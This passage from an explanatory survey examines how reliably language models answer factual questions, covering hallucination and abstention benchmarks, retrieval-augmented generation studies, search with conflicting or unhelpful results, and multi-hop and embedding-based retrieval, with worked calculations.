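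Epoch AI's scores now come closer to measuring how much a model can recall, but they no longer show whether it would tell a user when it doesn't know, which matters more for trust. The change also shows that abstention depends heavily on the prompt. If a user asks a chatbot for its best guess, it may answer without any sign that it doesn't know.

Training on the test questions is still a concern. Epoch AI suspects that one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, was trained on SimpleQA Verified. The questions and answers are public, so later models may also be trained on them.

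### Penalising wrong answers

AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues recommend. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software. An automated system generated the questions from authoritative publications, and they were intended to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answers.

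The models have no documents or tools, and they are instructed to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A grading model then sorts the responses into four groups. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a response in which the model says it isn't certain counts as not attempted.

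Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of responses that are correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted. The benchmark reports three measures:

- accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, including any it declined to answer. It is easy to mistake for the share of the model's answers that are wrong, which is usually much lower.

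In the first results, from November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. A model that declined every question would have had a net score of zero, and only 3 of the 36 models did better. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, at 4.8.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis updated its AA-Omniscience benchmark, replacing the questions that had become too easy and removing those it had published. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions, and its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. On the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard that autumn, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, compared with 46 for Claude Fable 5.1.

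### The chance that a given answer is right

A reader wants to know how likely an answer is to be right once the model has given it. None of the three measures gives this directly, but any two are enough to calculate it, leaving aside partly correct answers.

Claude Fable 5.1, for example, got 68% of questions right and had a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so 68 − 46 = 22% of its responses were wrong. The other 10% were abstentions or partly correct answers. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all responses that weren't fully correct, which is 22/(22 + 10), or about 69%. Leaving out partly correct answers, the chance that an answer was right is 68/(68 + 22), or about 76%, so about 24% of answers were wrong. Someone who thought the hallucination rate was the share of answers that were wrong would overestimate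 that share by a factor of almost three.

In general, if A is accuracy and H is the hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers is H(1 − A), and

chance that an answer is right = A/(A + H(1 − A))

Applying the same method to other published scores gives these approximate figures:

| Model and test version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Chance that an answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
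| GPT-5 (2025 version) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025 version) | 16% | 22% | 62% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (v1.1) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon did, but its answers were less reliable. About 1 in 4 of Claude's answers was wrong, compared with about 1 in 14 of Gemini's. Claude attempted more questions, which would help a user who can easily check the answers.

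Accuracy alone would also have been misleading in 2025. GPT-5 got more than twice as many questions right as Claude 4.5 Haiku, but both gave more wrong answers than right ones. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Haiku, with less knowledge but a lower hallucination rate, may suit systems that can pass difficult questions to a search tool.

These percentages apply only to the questions in the test, so the 93% figure doesn't mean 93% of Gemini's answers in everyday use are right. The v1.1 questions were chosen to be difficult for current models, and the instruction to abstain when unsure is stricter than most users' prompts.

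### How well abstention reflects confidence

SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience record whether a model answers but don't collect its confidence as a percentage, so they don't measure calibration directly. They show how reliable the answers a model does give are, which is a coarser measure.

The net score subtracts 1 point for each error, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. GPT-5's answers in the 2025 test were right about 44% of the time, so it would have scored higher by declining every question. Because the prompt included an instruction to answer only when confident, this result suggests that GPT-5 was badly overconfident on these questions or didn't follow the instruction well.

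Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions than its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, but its net score was the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the two 2026 models on the original questions and found that the newer one had higher accuracy (67.2%, compared with 65.4%) and a higher hallucination rate (72.6%, compared with 63.6%). By these figures, wrong answers rose from about 22.0% of the test to 23.8%, which matches the 1.8-point rise in right answers.

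Developers can change this behaviour a great deal. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a hallucination rate of 88% for that model in the 2025 version of the test. A later Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate on the v1.1 leaderboard, at 4%. The questions changed between the two versions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

A low rate is not enough to make a model useful, since a model that never answered would have a rate of zero. The totals also don't show whether a model knew some of the answers it withheld. To find out, researchers would need to run each model twice, once with permission to abstain and once with an instruction to guess, and then mark its guesses on the questions it had declined. If the model abstained mostly when it didn't know the answer, most of those guesses would be wrong.

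Agreement between repeated answers, which Kalai and colleagues used as a safeguard, may be another sign that an answer is reliable. A reader can check for it by asking the same question in a new conversation. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, but matching answers can also be wrong because a model can repeat an error.

### Facts that models store but fail to recall

A model can answer a question wrongly even when it has learned the fact. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to try to separate failures of storage from failures of recall, as Wang and colleagues had done with BART.

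They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it in something like its original context, for example when given the text leading up to it. They counted a fact as known only if the model could answer questions about it in different wordings and in both directions. If the fact is that A is B, the direct question is "What is A?" and the reverse question is "What is B?"

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26% to 34% when they had to answer immediately and 11% to 12% when they could write out intermediate reasoning first. These failure rates are probably higher than a user would see with a single question, because a model had to handle several versions of each question to pass.

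Storage is harder to measure than recall. The surrounding text in the storage test didn't contain the answer, but it may have given enough clues for a model to guess it. Some facts counted as stored may have been guessed, so the true figure could be below 95%. But the models also did well at picking the right answer from a list, even on reverse questions that they found hard to answer without options, which would be hard to explain if they had no knowledge of the facts.

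Calderon and Yona found that models stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them much less often. Reasoning before answering helped most with rare facts and reverse questions. In models trained to reason this way, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not immediately recalled, but only 5% to 15% of those that were not stored. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

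The singleton rate does not explain these failures, since the models had seen most of the facts. BART forgot most of what it was taught once it had been trained on a few thousand passages. Current models retain far more, but whether they can produce a fact still depends partly on how a user asks for it. If an answer is wrong or uncertain, rewording the question or offering possible answers to choose from might help.

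### Common questions

Closed-book answers are probably more reliable on ordinary questions than on the newer benchmarks, whose makers chose hard questions. When Haas and colleagues chose among similar questions, they preferred ones that three leading models had all got wrong. They later dropped questions that all three got right. Artificial Analysis also removed questions that had become too easy. A model that answers 70% of the remaining questions correctly may do far better on questions about capital cities or famous authors.

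One reason to expect this is that training data repeat well-known facts so often. Calderon and Yona's comparison of popular and rare facts also supports it. The saturation of Natural Questions, a benchmark of real Google searches, is further evidence, though models may have improved on it partly because they saw the questions in training.

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts each model's accuracy for the difficulty of its questions. The difficulty estimate combines how hard the particular facts are with how well known the subject is, judged from measures such as page views and the length of its Wikipedia article. Two models with the same raw accuracy can therefore get different scores if one had harder questions.

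Their questions are also closer to how people use chatbots. Each asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts, such as a person's occupation, place of birth and children. Longer answers have more chances to include an error. A model that got each fact right 95% of the time would score 95% on a short-answer benchmark, but if its errors were independent, it would get all three facts right only about 86% of the time.

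When little depends on the answer, it is usually reasonable to rely on a current model's closed-book answer to a simple question about a well-known, stable fact. But it is difficult to tell which questions fit that description. A famous person's birthplace may be common knowledge while the name of their first employer is not, and a model can answer both questions in the same confident tone. The answer to a common question can also change. Many people ask who holds a political office, but a model answering from parametric memory can only name someone it learned about in training, as T5 did with the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland.

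## What retrieval adds: comparisons with and without documents

A system that searches documents can name a newly elected politician if its collection includes a recent enough page, but it can also pick up mistakes from the pages it finds. Researchers measure the overall effect by giving a model the same questions with and without documents.

### How the 2020 RAG model combines passages

The first system called RAG combines a dense retriever with a 400-million-parameter version of BART. Lewis and colleagues write x for the question, z for a passage and y for the answer.

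The retriever keeps the few passages whose vectors d(z) have the highest dot products with the question's vector q(x). It then converts the dot products into weights that add up to 1:

p(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x))

BART reads the question together with one passage at a time and gives a probability for each possible next token. The system can combine these probabilities in two ways. RAG-Sequence uses one passage for the whole answer. Its formula is the weighted sum given earlier, with the answer's probability written out token by token:

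p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) × Π_i p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here Π_i means multiplying over the tokens of the answer. RAG-Token takes the weighted sum afresh at each token, so different passages can supply different parts of the answer:

p(y | x) ≈ Π_i Σ_z p(z | x) × p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Suppose someone asks for the month and year in which a bridge opened. Passage A gives only the year, 1931, and passage B gives only the month, May. If their dot products are 10.4 and 10.0, their weights are about 0.6 and 0.4. Treat "May" and "1931" as one token each, with these probabilities:

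| | Weight | Probability of "May" | Probability of "1931" after "May" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Passage B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

RAG-Sequence gives "May 1931" a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. RAG-Token gives it (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.42 × 0.58, or about 0.24. RAG-Token does better here because the answer needs both passages. But if the passages were about two different bridges, RAG-Token would be more likely than RAG-Sequence to produce a date that neither passage supports.

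Training raises the probability of the correct answer, which gives more weight to passages that make that answer likely, so no one has to label the right passage for each question. It changes only BART and the network that encodes questions, while the passage vectors stay fixed.

BART's parametric memory still contributes to the output when passages are retrieved. In one test, RAG-Token wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway using five passages. The passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* strongly influenced the first token of that title, but no passage had a strong influence on the rest. BART could complete the title from the words "The Sun" without any passage.

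The table compares RAG's exact-match scores with those Lewis and colleagues list for closed-book T5. These T5 scores are higher than the ones given earlier, especially on TriviaQA, where the test set is different.

| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 34.5 | 50.1 | 37.4 |
| T5 with salient span masking | 36.6 | 60.5 | 44.7 |
| RAG-Token | 44.1 | 66.1 | 45.5 |
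| RAG-Sequence | 44.5 | 68.0 | 45.2 |

RAG did better on all three with a much smaller generator, though its lead on WebQuestions was under a point. T5 is a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. Closed-book BART is a closer match, and it scored 18 points below RAG on Natural Questions in the overlap study described earlier. Lewis and colleagues also had evaluators compare 452 pairs of quiz clues, with one clue in each pair written by BART and the other by RAG-Token. The evaluators judged RAG's clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and BART's in 7.1%.

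### Updating answers by replacing the documents

Lewis and colleagues also tested whether they could update RAG's answers without retraining it. They listed 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" They kept the model the same and switched between Wikipedia snapshots from the two dates.

| Wikipedia snapshot | Correct for 2016 leaders | Correct for 2018 leaders |
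|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

Changing the snapshot changed most of the answers, so on these questions the system depended heavily on its documents. T5 or BART would have needed more training to learn the new names. But a retrieval system with an old collection will usually give old answers, as the 4% figure shows.

### Famous and obscure subjects

*When Not to Trust Language Models* compared ten models on PopQA, the set of 14,000 questions that records how popular each subject is. In the retrieval tests, each model received the question and the top-ranked Wikipedia paragraph. These are the results for the strongest model, a version of GPT-3, as shares of all questions:

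| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right without retrieval | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong without retrieval | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval corrected 17% of GPT-3's answers and spoiled 10%, for a net gain of 7 points. The spoiled answers made up almost 30% of those it got right without retrieval. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer for 88% of the corrected questions but only 14% of the spoiled ones.

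In many of the cases where retrieval turned a right answer into a wrong one, the retrieved paragraph was about the wrong person or thing. For example, GPT-3 correctly identified Michael Shelley as a singer-songwriter when it answered from memory. The retriever then found a page about a mathematician with the same name, and GPT-3 changed its answer to match.

Retrieval helped most with obscure subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, closed-book accuracy was 15% for a model with 6 billion parameters and 19% for GPT-3, so a larger model made little difference. A model with 2.7 billion parameters did better than GPT-3 on these questions when it had retrieved text. For popular subjects, GPT-3 was at least as accurate without retrieval as with it.

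This suggests retrieving only when the subject is obscure. The best system in the study did so, using a separate popularity threshold for each type of question, and reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. Selective retrieval may be harder outside the test, because PopQA's questions follow templates that make the subject easy to identify and look up.

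### A better retriever or a larger model

Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026) asked in *IRB* whether developers should spend their effort on the retriever or the generator. They built a test from Wikipedia sentences that cite web pages. They used a language model to help turn each sentence into a question, and the cited pages became the documents the retriever should find. The final set had 1,000 questions, a fifth of them based on a false premise. Students checked a sample of 200 and found 94.5% sound.

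Eight models answered the questions closed-book and then with five retrieved documents. The table shows the percentage correct for four of the models on questions that needed a single step.

| Model | Closed-book | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.4 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.3 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 7.7 | 73.5 |

These gains are large partly because the questions came from articles about 2024 and 2025, which were too recent to be covered in much of the models' training. Retrieval also shrank GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.1 mini from 28 points to 3.

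The retriever's success mattered much more. GPT-4.1 mini answered 71.8% of questions correctly when the retriever found all the correct documents and 38.4% when it didn't. GPT-4.1 scored 74.2% and 38.4%. Do and colleagues conclude that improving the retriever is likely to be the more cost-effective choice. The comparison probably exaggerates the retriever's effect, because questions whose documents are hard to find may also be harder in other ways. But Lewis and colleagues had found a large effect when they tested different retrievers on the same questions. Replacing RAG's dense retriever with BM25 lowered its score on Natural Questions from 44.0 to 31.8.

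A stronger generator is still useful when retrieval fails. In those cases, GPT-5 got 55.4% right and 18.1% wrong and declined the rest, while GPT-4.1 got 38.4% right and 31.0% wrong. GPT-5 was also better at keeping answers it already had. On questions with a sound premise that it could answer closed-book, it was still right 87.9% of the time after a failed search, compared with 68.9% for GPT-4.1. Retrieving more documents increased both right and wrong answers in the two models that Do and colleagues tested, because the models declined less often.

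By contrast, *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026), a large medical study, argues that the main obstacle is models' limited ability to use evidence. The study tested five open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten sets of medical questions, using four retrievers and four document collections. Retrieval usually added no more than 1 or 2 points. On multiple-choice questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 82.8% without documents and at most 80.9% with them.

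Differences between the two studies may explain this. Do and colleagues built their collection from the pages cited for the facts in question, so it contained the evidence needed. The medical collections, which included PubMed abstracts, textbooks and Yahoo Answers, were not guaranteed to contain it. The biggest gain came where the questions and collection matched best. On questions that experts had based on PubMed articles, searching PubMed raised the small Llama model's score from 21.7 to 27.4. That score measures overlap with a reference answer's wording, so it could also miss some improvements in accuracy.

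Small models seem to have trouble using documents. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model answered 19.5% of 200 questions correctly without retrieval. It scored about 7 points lower with retrieved passages, even when told to use them only if they helped. For models of this size or smaller, passages containing the answer disrupted previously correct answers about as often as poor passages did.

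Retrieval helps more capable models when they lack the relevant knowledge. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) used 250 questions about fusion research. Retrieval raised Gemma 4's average score from 34.7 to 48.5, but the larger GPT-5.4 gained little. When two models both lack the knowledge, the larger one needs documents too. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested two models on the fictional world of Aventuria, and both scored close to the minimum without retrieval. The larger one made up answers using real names from elsewhere in Aventuria, which a reader might find more convincing than invented names.

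### Conflicting and unhelpful search results

The open web contains many pages that are outdated or contradict each other. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SealQA*, wrote questions for which a web search returns conflicting answers or no correct answer. They revised the questions until several models failed, so the scores are much lower than they would be on ordinary questions. These are results on the larger set, which has 254 questions:

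| Model | How it received search results | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT's own search | 37.8% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | ChatGPT's own search | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Google results added to the prompt | 15.0% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | ChatGPT's own search | 13.8% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Google results added to the prompt | 22.4% | 11.0% |

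On the 111 hardest questions, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 15.3% to 43.2%. Pham and colleagues tested it after publishing the questions, so some of them may have been in its training data or turned up in its online searches.

Search halved DeepSeek-R1's accuracy. Even on questions whose answers never change, accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2%. The two GPT-4.1 rows suggest that how a model searches matters. ChatGPT's search lets the model write its own queries, while the other method adds a batch of results to the prompt.

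GPT-4.1 gained about 7 points from search when the results conflicted and 4 points when none of them was helpful. Conflicting results at least include the right answer. But even when Pham and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 only pages that supported the correct answer, each model still got about half the questions wrong.

### Questions that have no answer

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) examines how search affects whether a model declines to answer questions that have no definite answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. It tests nine models with and without a Wikipedia search on 1,188 questions. Half of the questions have no definite answer because they ask about the unknown, contain a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out necessary context ("What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the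 country or the US state). The other half are similar questions, matched to these, that do have answers.

Xie and colleagues report that search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% on average, a relative increase of 24.0%. It also reduced correct abstention from 54.7% to 47.7%, a relative decrease of 12.8%.

Even a 7-point drop in abstention overstates the effect of search on most models. The individual models' abstention rates without search average 53.6%, not 54.7%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, fell from 60.8% to 27.5% with search. The other eight fell by only 2.5 points on average, from 52.7% to 50.2%, while their accuracy on answerable questions rose by 12.6 points.

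One likely reason for the drop is that documents mostly record what people know and rarely mention that a question has no answer. When all the relevant evidence retrieved for an unanswerable question seemed to support an answer, models abstained less than 20% of the time. When all of it indicated that there was no answer, they abstained about 90% of the time or more. Only 13–22% of the retrieved documents indicated that there was no answer.

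Telling six of the models in the prompt that they could abstain made up for much of this. It raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 1.5 points.

Stronger models may also use search to spot false premises. For example, Do and colleagues asked which geological formation in Peru contains fossils of a certain species, though the fossils are not from Peru. With retrieval, GPT-5 identified 50.5% of such questions, up from 24% closed-book, while GPT-4.1 mini fell from 10% to 1.5%.

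### Cost and delay

A closed-book model processes less text and needs no search. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, GPT-3 cost $0.46 per 1,000 questions without retrieval and $3.08 with one retrieved paragraph per question. Prices have changed since, but a longer input still takes more computation. Adding the paragraph also nearly doubled the response time of a model with 6 billion parameters.

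Search assistants often search more than once. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same search engine and a set of difficult questions. Each model averaged between 3.2 and 4.7 searches per question.

Xie and colleagues measured the cost of each correct response, counting a correct abstention as correct:

cost = (tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches) ÷ correct responses

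Search doubled the average cost, from 382 to 765, calculated with coefficients that reflect typical prices. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini on answerable questions peaked at around seven searches, but its costs kept rising with further searches.

The quality of the collection affects cost as well as accuracy. When Xie and colleagues replaced a current copy of Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web text, accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 1.3 points, but costs were 3.6 times as high because the models searched more. Searching the live web gave the highest accuracy, 72.3% compared with 71.4% for Wikipedia, but also the lowest rate of correct abstention.

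### Where closed-book answers do well

A closed-book system is simpler to run because it has no document collection to keep up to date and no retriever that can fail. A bad web page can affect its answers only if the model learned from that page in training. A closed-book system can also draw on patterns from its whole training data, while a retrieval system usually works from a handful of passages. This may help with questions that ask for an explanation or for judgement about a case, where no single passage contains the answer.

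Tests of long answers give some support to this. OpenAI measured the hallucination rate of GPT-5's thinking model, defined as the share of factual claims that contain an error, with browsing off and on. Browsing lowered the rate from 1.1% to 0.7% on questions about concepts, from 1.4% to 0.8% on questions about particular objects, and from 3.7% to 1.0% on biographies. It made little difference in absolute terms when the model explained general concepts, but it removed most of the errors about people's lives.

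### What a reader can check

Retrieved text can make an error easier to spot. The page that caused GPT-3's error was titled "Michael Shelley (mathematician)", so someone looking for the singer could have seen the mix-up at once. If GPT-3 had confused the two men from memory, the answer would not have shown why it was wrong.

Readers can also use a passage to spot a lucky guess. GPT-3 was asked which country Pierre is in, meaning the city in South Dakota. It was given a passage about a basketball player with that surname and correctly answered the United States. A reader who opened the passage would see that it doesn't support the answer.

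Checking is harder when the sources disagree. Pham and colleagues gave five researchers 50 of their questions, with unlimited use of Google and up to 15 minutes per question. The researchers answered 38.8% correctly on average. When they instead received five pages for each question, one with the correct answer and four with conflicting or misleading information, they got only 50.4% right.

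## Questions that one retrieval step cannot answer

Some questions need facts from two documents but lack the words to find one of them. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Answering Complex Open-Domain Questions with Multi-Hop Dense Retrieval*, give the example "Mick Carter is the landlord of a public house located at what address?" A search should find the page about Mick Carter, a character in the British soap opera *EastEnders*, because the question names him. His page gives the name of his pub, The Queen Victoria, and the pub's own page gives the address. But "Queen Victoria" is not in the question, so a single search may rank the pub's page below many others about landlords and pubs.

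Each step from a query to a document is a hop, and a question that needs facts from several documents is a multi-hop question. This one is a bridge question, because the system needs a name from the first document to find the second.

Closed-book models also do badly on multi-hop questions. Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned BART to answer them without documents, and the gap between it and retrieval systems was much larger than on simple questions. They suggest this is because a single passage of training text often states a simple fact outright, while the facts needed for a multi-hop question are usually scattered across passages.

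### The HotpotQA questions

*HOTPOTQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is a widely used set of multi-hop questions. Crowd workers wrote its 112,779 questions from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs.

For bridge questions, Yang and colleagues chose the pairs by following links. If the opening paragraph of one article links to another, the subject of the second article can serve as the bridge. For example, to find the birth date of Radiohead's singer and songwriter, a reader must first work out that this is Thom Yorke. Yang and colleagues used only hand-picked pages as bridges, because some pages, such as those about countries, have little in common with many of the articles that link to them.

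The dataset also has comparison questions, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. These still need two documents, but they name both subjects, so a system can search for each directly. Some have yes-or-no answers. Yang and colleagues point out that a reader could answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" from one band's page, but would need both pages to say whether the bands come from the same country.

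The workers also marked the supporting facts, the sentences someone would need to reach the answer. One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of the album *Apple*. For this question, they marked three sentences about Mother Love Bone, which identify the singer Andrew Wood, and two about an album by his earlier band, Malfunkshun. Researchers can therefore score a system's evidence separately from its answer. However, later work found that many HotpotQA questions need only one document.

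The test has two versions. In the distractor version, the system receives the two correct paragraphs mixed with eight similar ones. In the full-wiki version, it has to find the correct two among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

### Using one passage to find the next

Xiong and colleagues extended the dense retriever described earlier to handle several hops. After the first search, their system adds a retrieved passage to the question, encodes the two together, and searches again with the new vector. In the Mick Carter example, the second query includes the words "Queen Victoria".

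For a question q and a sequence of passages p₁ … pₙ, the probability of choosing the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(p₁ … pₙ | q) = Π_t P(pₜ | q, p₁ … pₜ₋₁)

At each step, the system turns dot products into probabilities much as RAG does. HotpotQA questions use two hops, so n = 2.

The top result of the first search may be wrong, so the system uses beam search, which keeps several candidates at each step. It runs a second search for each candidate and ranks the resulting pairs by the sum of their dot products. Suppose the first search gives another landlord's page a score of 10.2 and Mick Carter's page 10.0. A system that kept only the top page would never reach The Queen Victoria. Beam search keeps both pages. The second search from Mick Carter's page might then find the pub's page with a score of 12.0, while the best result from the other landlord's page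 scores 9.5. The correct pair would rank first, with a total of 22.0 against 19.7.

These are the retrieval results on HotpotQA, as percentages:

| Retriever | Recall at 2 | Recall at 10 | Recall at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term matching | 10.3 | 29.1 | 36.8 |
| Term matching, plus linked pages | 17.3 | 50.0 | 62.7 |
| Single-hop dense retrieval | 25.2 | 45.4 | 52.1 |
| Multi-hop dense retrieval | 65.9 | 77.5 | 80.2 |

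*Combining Lexical and Dense Retrieval for Computationally Efficient Multi-hop Question Answering* (Sidiropoulos, Voskarides and colleagues, 2021) uses a strict measure of recall, in which a question counts only if the retriever finds both of the needed passages. A retriever that found Mick Carter's page but missed the pub's would get no credit for that question.

The second search raised recall at 2 by about 41 percentage points. When Sidiropoulos and colleagues trained both kinds of dense retriever on a single graphics card, recall at 2 was 11.6% for the single-hop version and 44.0% for the multi-hop one.

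Training on passages in a fixed order was essential for Xiong and colleagues' retriever. Without it, recall at 2 fell to 17.6%, which is worse than single-hop retrieval.

A deployed system must also decide how many searches a question needs. Xiong and colleagues trained one retriever on both HotpotQA and Natural Questions and had it decide after the first search whether to stop. The answer appeared in its first 20 results for 78.1% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 83.4% for a version trained only on multi-hop questions. On Natural Questions, the drop was about 1 point.

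### Which questions remain hard

Xiong and colleagues describe retrieval for comparison questions as almost solved, and most of the remaining errors were on bridge questions. Their extractive reader answered 79.0% of comparison questions correctly and 57.4% of bridge questions. Retrieval explains only part of that difference, because many comparison questions have two possible answers, so a guess is right about half the time.

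One possible remedy is to split a bridge question into simpler ones. Xiong and colleagues tried this on a sample of 100 bridge questions, with human-written sub-questions. The Mick Carter question became one about which pub he runs and another about that pub's address. They put the correct name, The Queen Victoria, into the second question, an advantage a real system wouldn't have.

Splitting the questions still didn't help. With the sub-questions, recall was 50.0% at 2 and 67.6% at 20, compared with 54.9% and 70.6% for the original method. The differences are only three to five questions, too few to show that splitting is worse.

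Sub-questions can leave out useful context. One question asked when the album with the Notorious B.I.G. song "Unbelievable" came out. The second sub-question asked only when the album *Ready to Die* came out, and the retriever found an album of the same name by the Stooges.

Xiong and colleagues inspected 50 bridge questions for which the system had failed to choose the expected passages, even after a second model re-ranked the results. For half of them, the system had found different passages that also supported the answer. One question was which languages Sacagawea's son spoke. The expected evidence was his biography and a page about a place in Oregon named after him. The system instead found the biography through a page about a novel based on his life.

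After re-ranking, the system's top pair matched the expected one for 81.2% of questions. Xiong and colleagues estimate that the top pair was valid for about 90%, which would include about half of the other 18.8%. A score that compares citations with one approved set can therefore make a system's evidence look worse than it is, because other passages may also support the answer.

### How misses compound

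Many of the real errors involved exact wording, which dense retrievers often miss. Sidiropoulos and colleagues cite a question about the defence lawyer of a German woman who underwent Catholic exorcism rites. The page about Anneliese Michel uses almost the same words as the question, but the multi-hop dense retriever chose a page about an alleged Austrian witch. Because its second search started from the wrong person, it had little chance of finding the right lawyer, and it returned a sixteenth-century church lawyer.

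A system that used term matching and re-ranking for the first hop handled retrieval correctly for this question but made other errors. When asked which poker player had appeared in the 2015 film *Extraction*, it started with the wrong player. The dense retriever started with the film and found the right player.

Let rₜ be the chance of finding the passage for hop t, given that the system has found all the earlier ones. The chance of finding the whole chain is

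r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

If each search succeeds 90% of the time, the system finds the complete evidence for 81% of two-hop questions, 73% of three-hop questions and 66% of four-hop questions. It would reach 90% on four-hop questions only if each search succeeded 97.4% of the time.

Repeated attempts can offset this. Two independent attempts at each hop raise the success rate per hop from 90% to 99%, and the system then completes 96% of four-hop chains. But repeating the same query on the same index normally returns the same passages, so the system has to detect the failure and reword the query.

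### The limit of a single vector

Dense retrievers can also fail when the question contains all the words needed to find the documents. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that when a retriever represents each query and each document with one vector, the number of dimensions in the vectors limits which combinations of documents a search can return.

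Take n documents, each with a vector of length 1 made up of d numbers. A search returns the k documents whose vectors have the highest dot products with the query's vector, which also has length 1. Suppose that for every possible set of k documents there is a query that returns exactly that set, with each document in the set scoring at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. The margin γ leaves room for noise. Then

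C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, so d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets.

The proof works by showing that two queries that return different sets must be at least 2γ apart. Each set contains a document that the other lacks, so the two queries rank these documents in opposite orders. The difference between the two documents' scores must therefore change by at least 4γ from one query to the other. Moving a query by some distance can change this difference by at most twice that distance, so a change of 4γ requires a distance of at least 2γ.

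Balls of radius γ around each query don't overlap, and they all fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, the larger ball has ((1 + γ)/γ)^d times the volume of each small one, so there can be at most that many queries.

With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, returning every possible pair would need at least 12 dimensions, every set of 10 at least 52, and every set of 1,000 at least 3,296. With ten million documents, returning every set of 1,000 would need at least 4,257 dimensions, more than the roughly 4,096 in the largest models that researchers use.

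Real retrievers need far more than this minimum. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT, in which each of 50,000 short documents lists things that one person likes. Its 1,000 queries all have the form "who likes X?", and each has two correct documents. The correct documents all come from a group of 46, and the queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs in that group.

The best single-vector models struggled to include even 20% of the correct documents in their first 100 results, while BM25, which matches words, was nearly perfect. In a smaller version of the test with only 46 documents, the single-vector models still missed some correct documents in their first 20 results. But Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given the 46 documents and the queries in one prompt.

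The theorem doesn't fully explain these failures. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the 46-document test, 12 dimensions were enough. The models they tested had at least 1,024, so much of that capacity evidently goes unused. Training one of the models on similar examples hardly helped.

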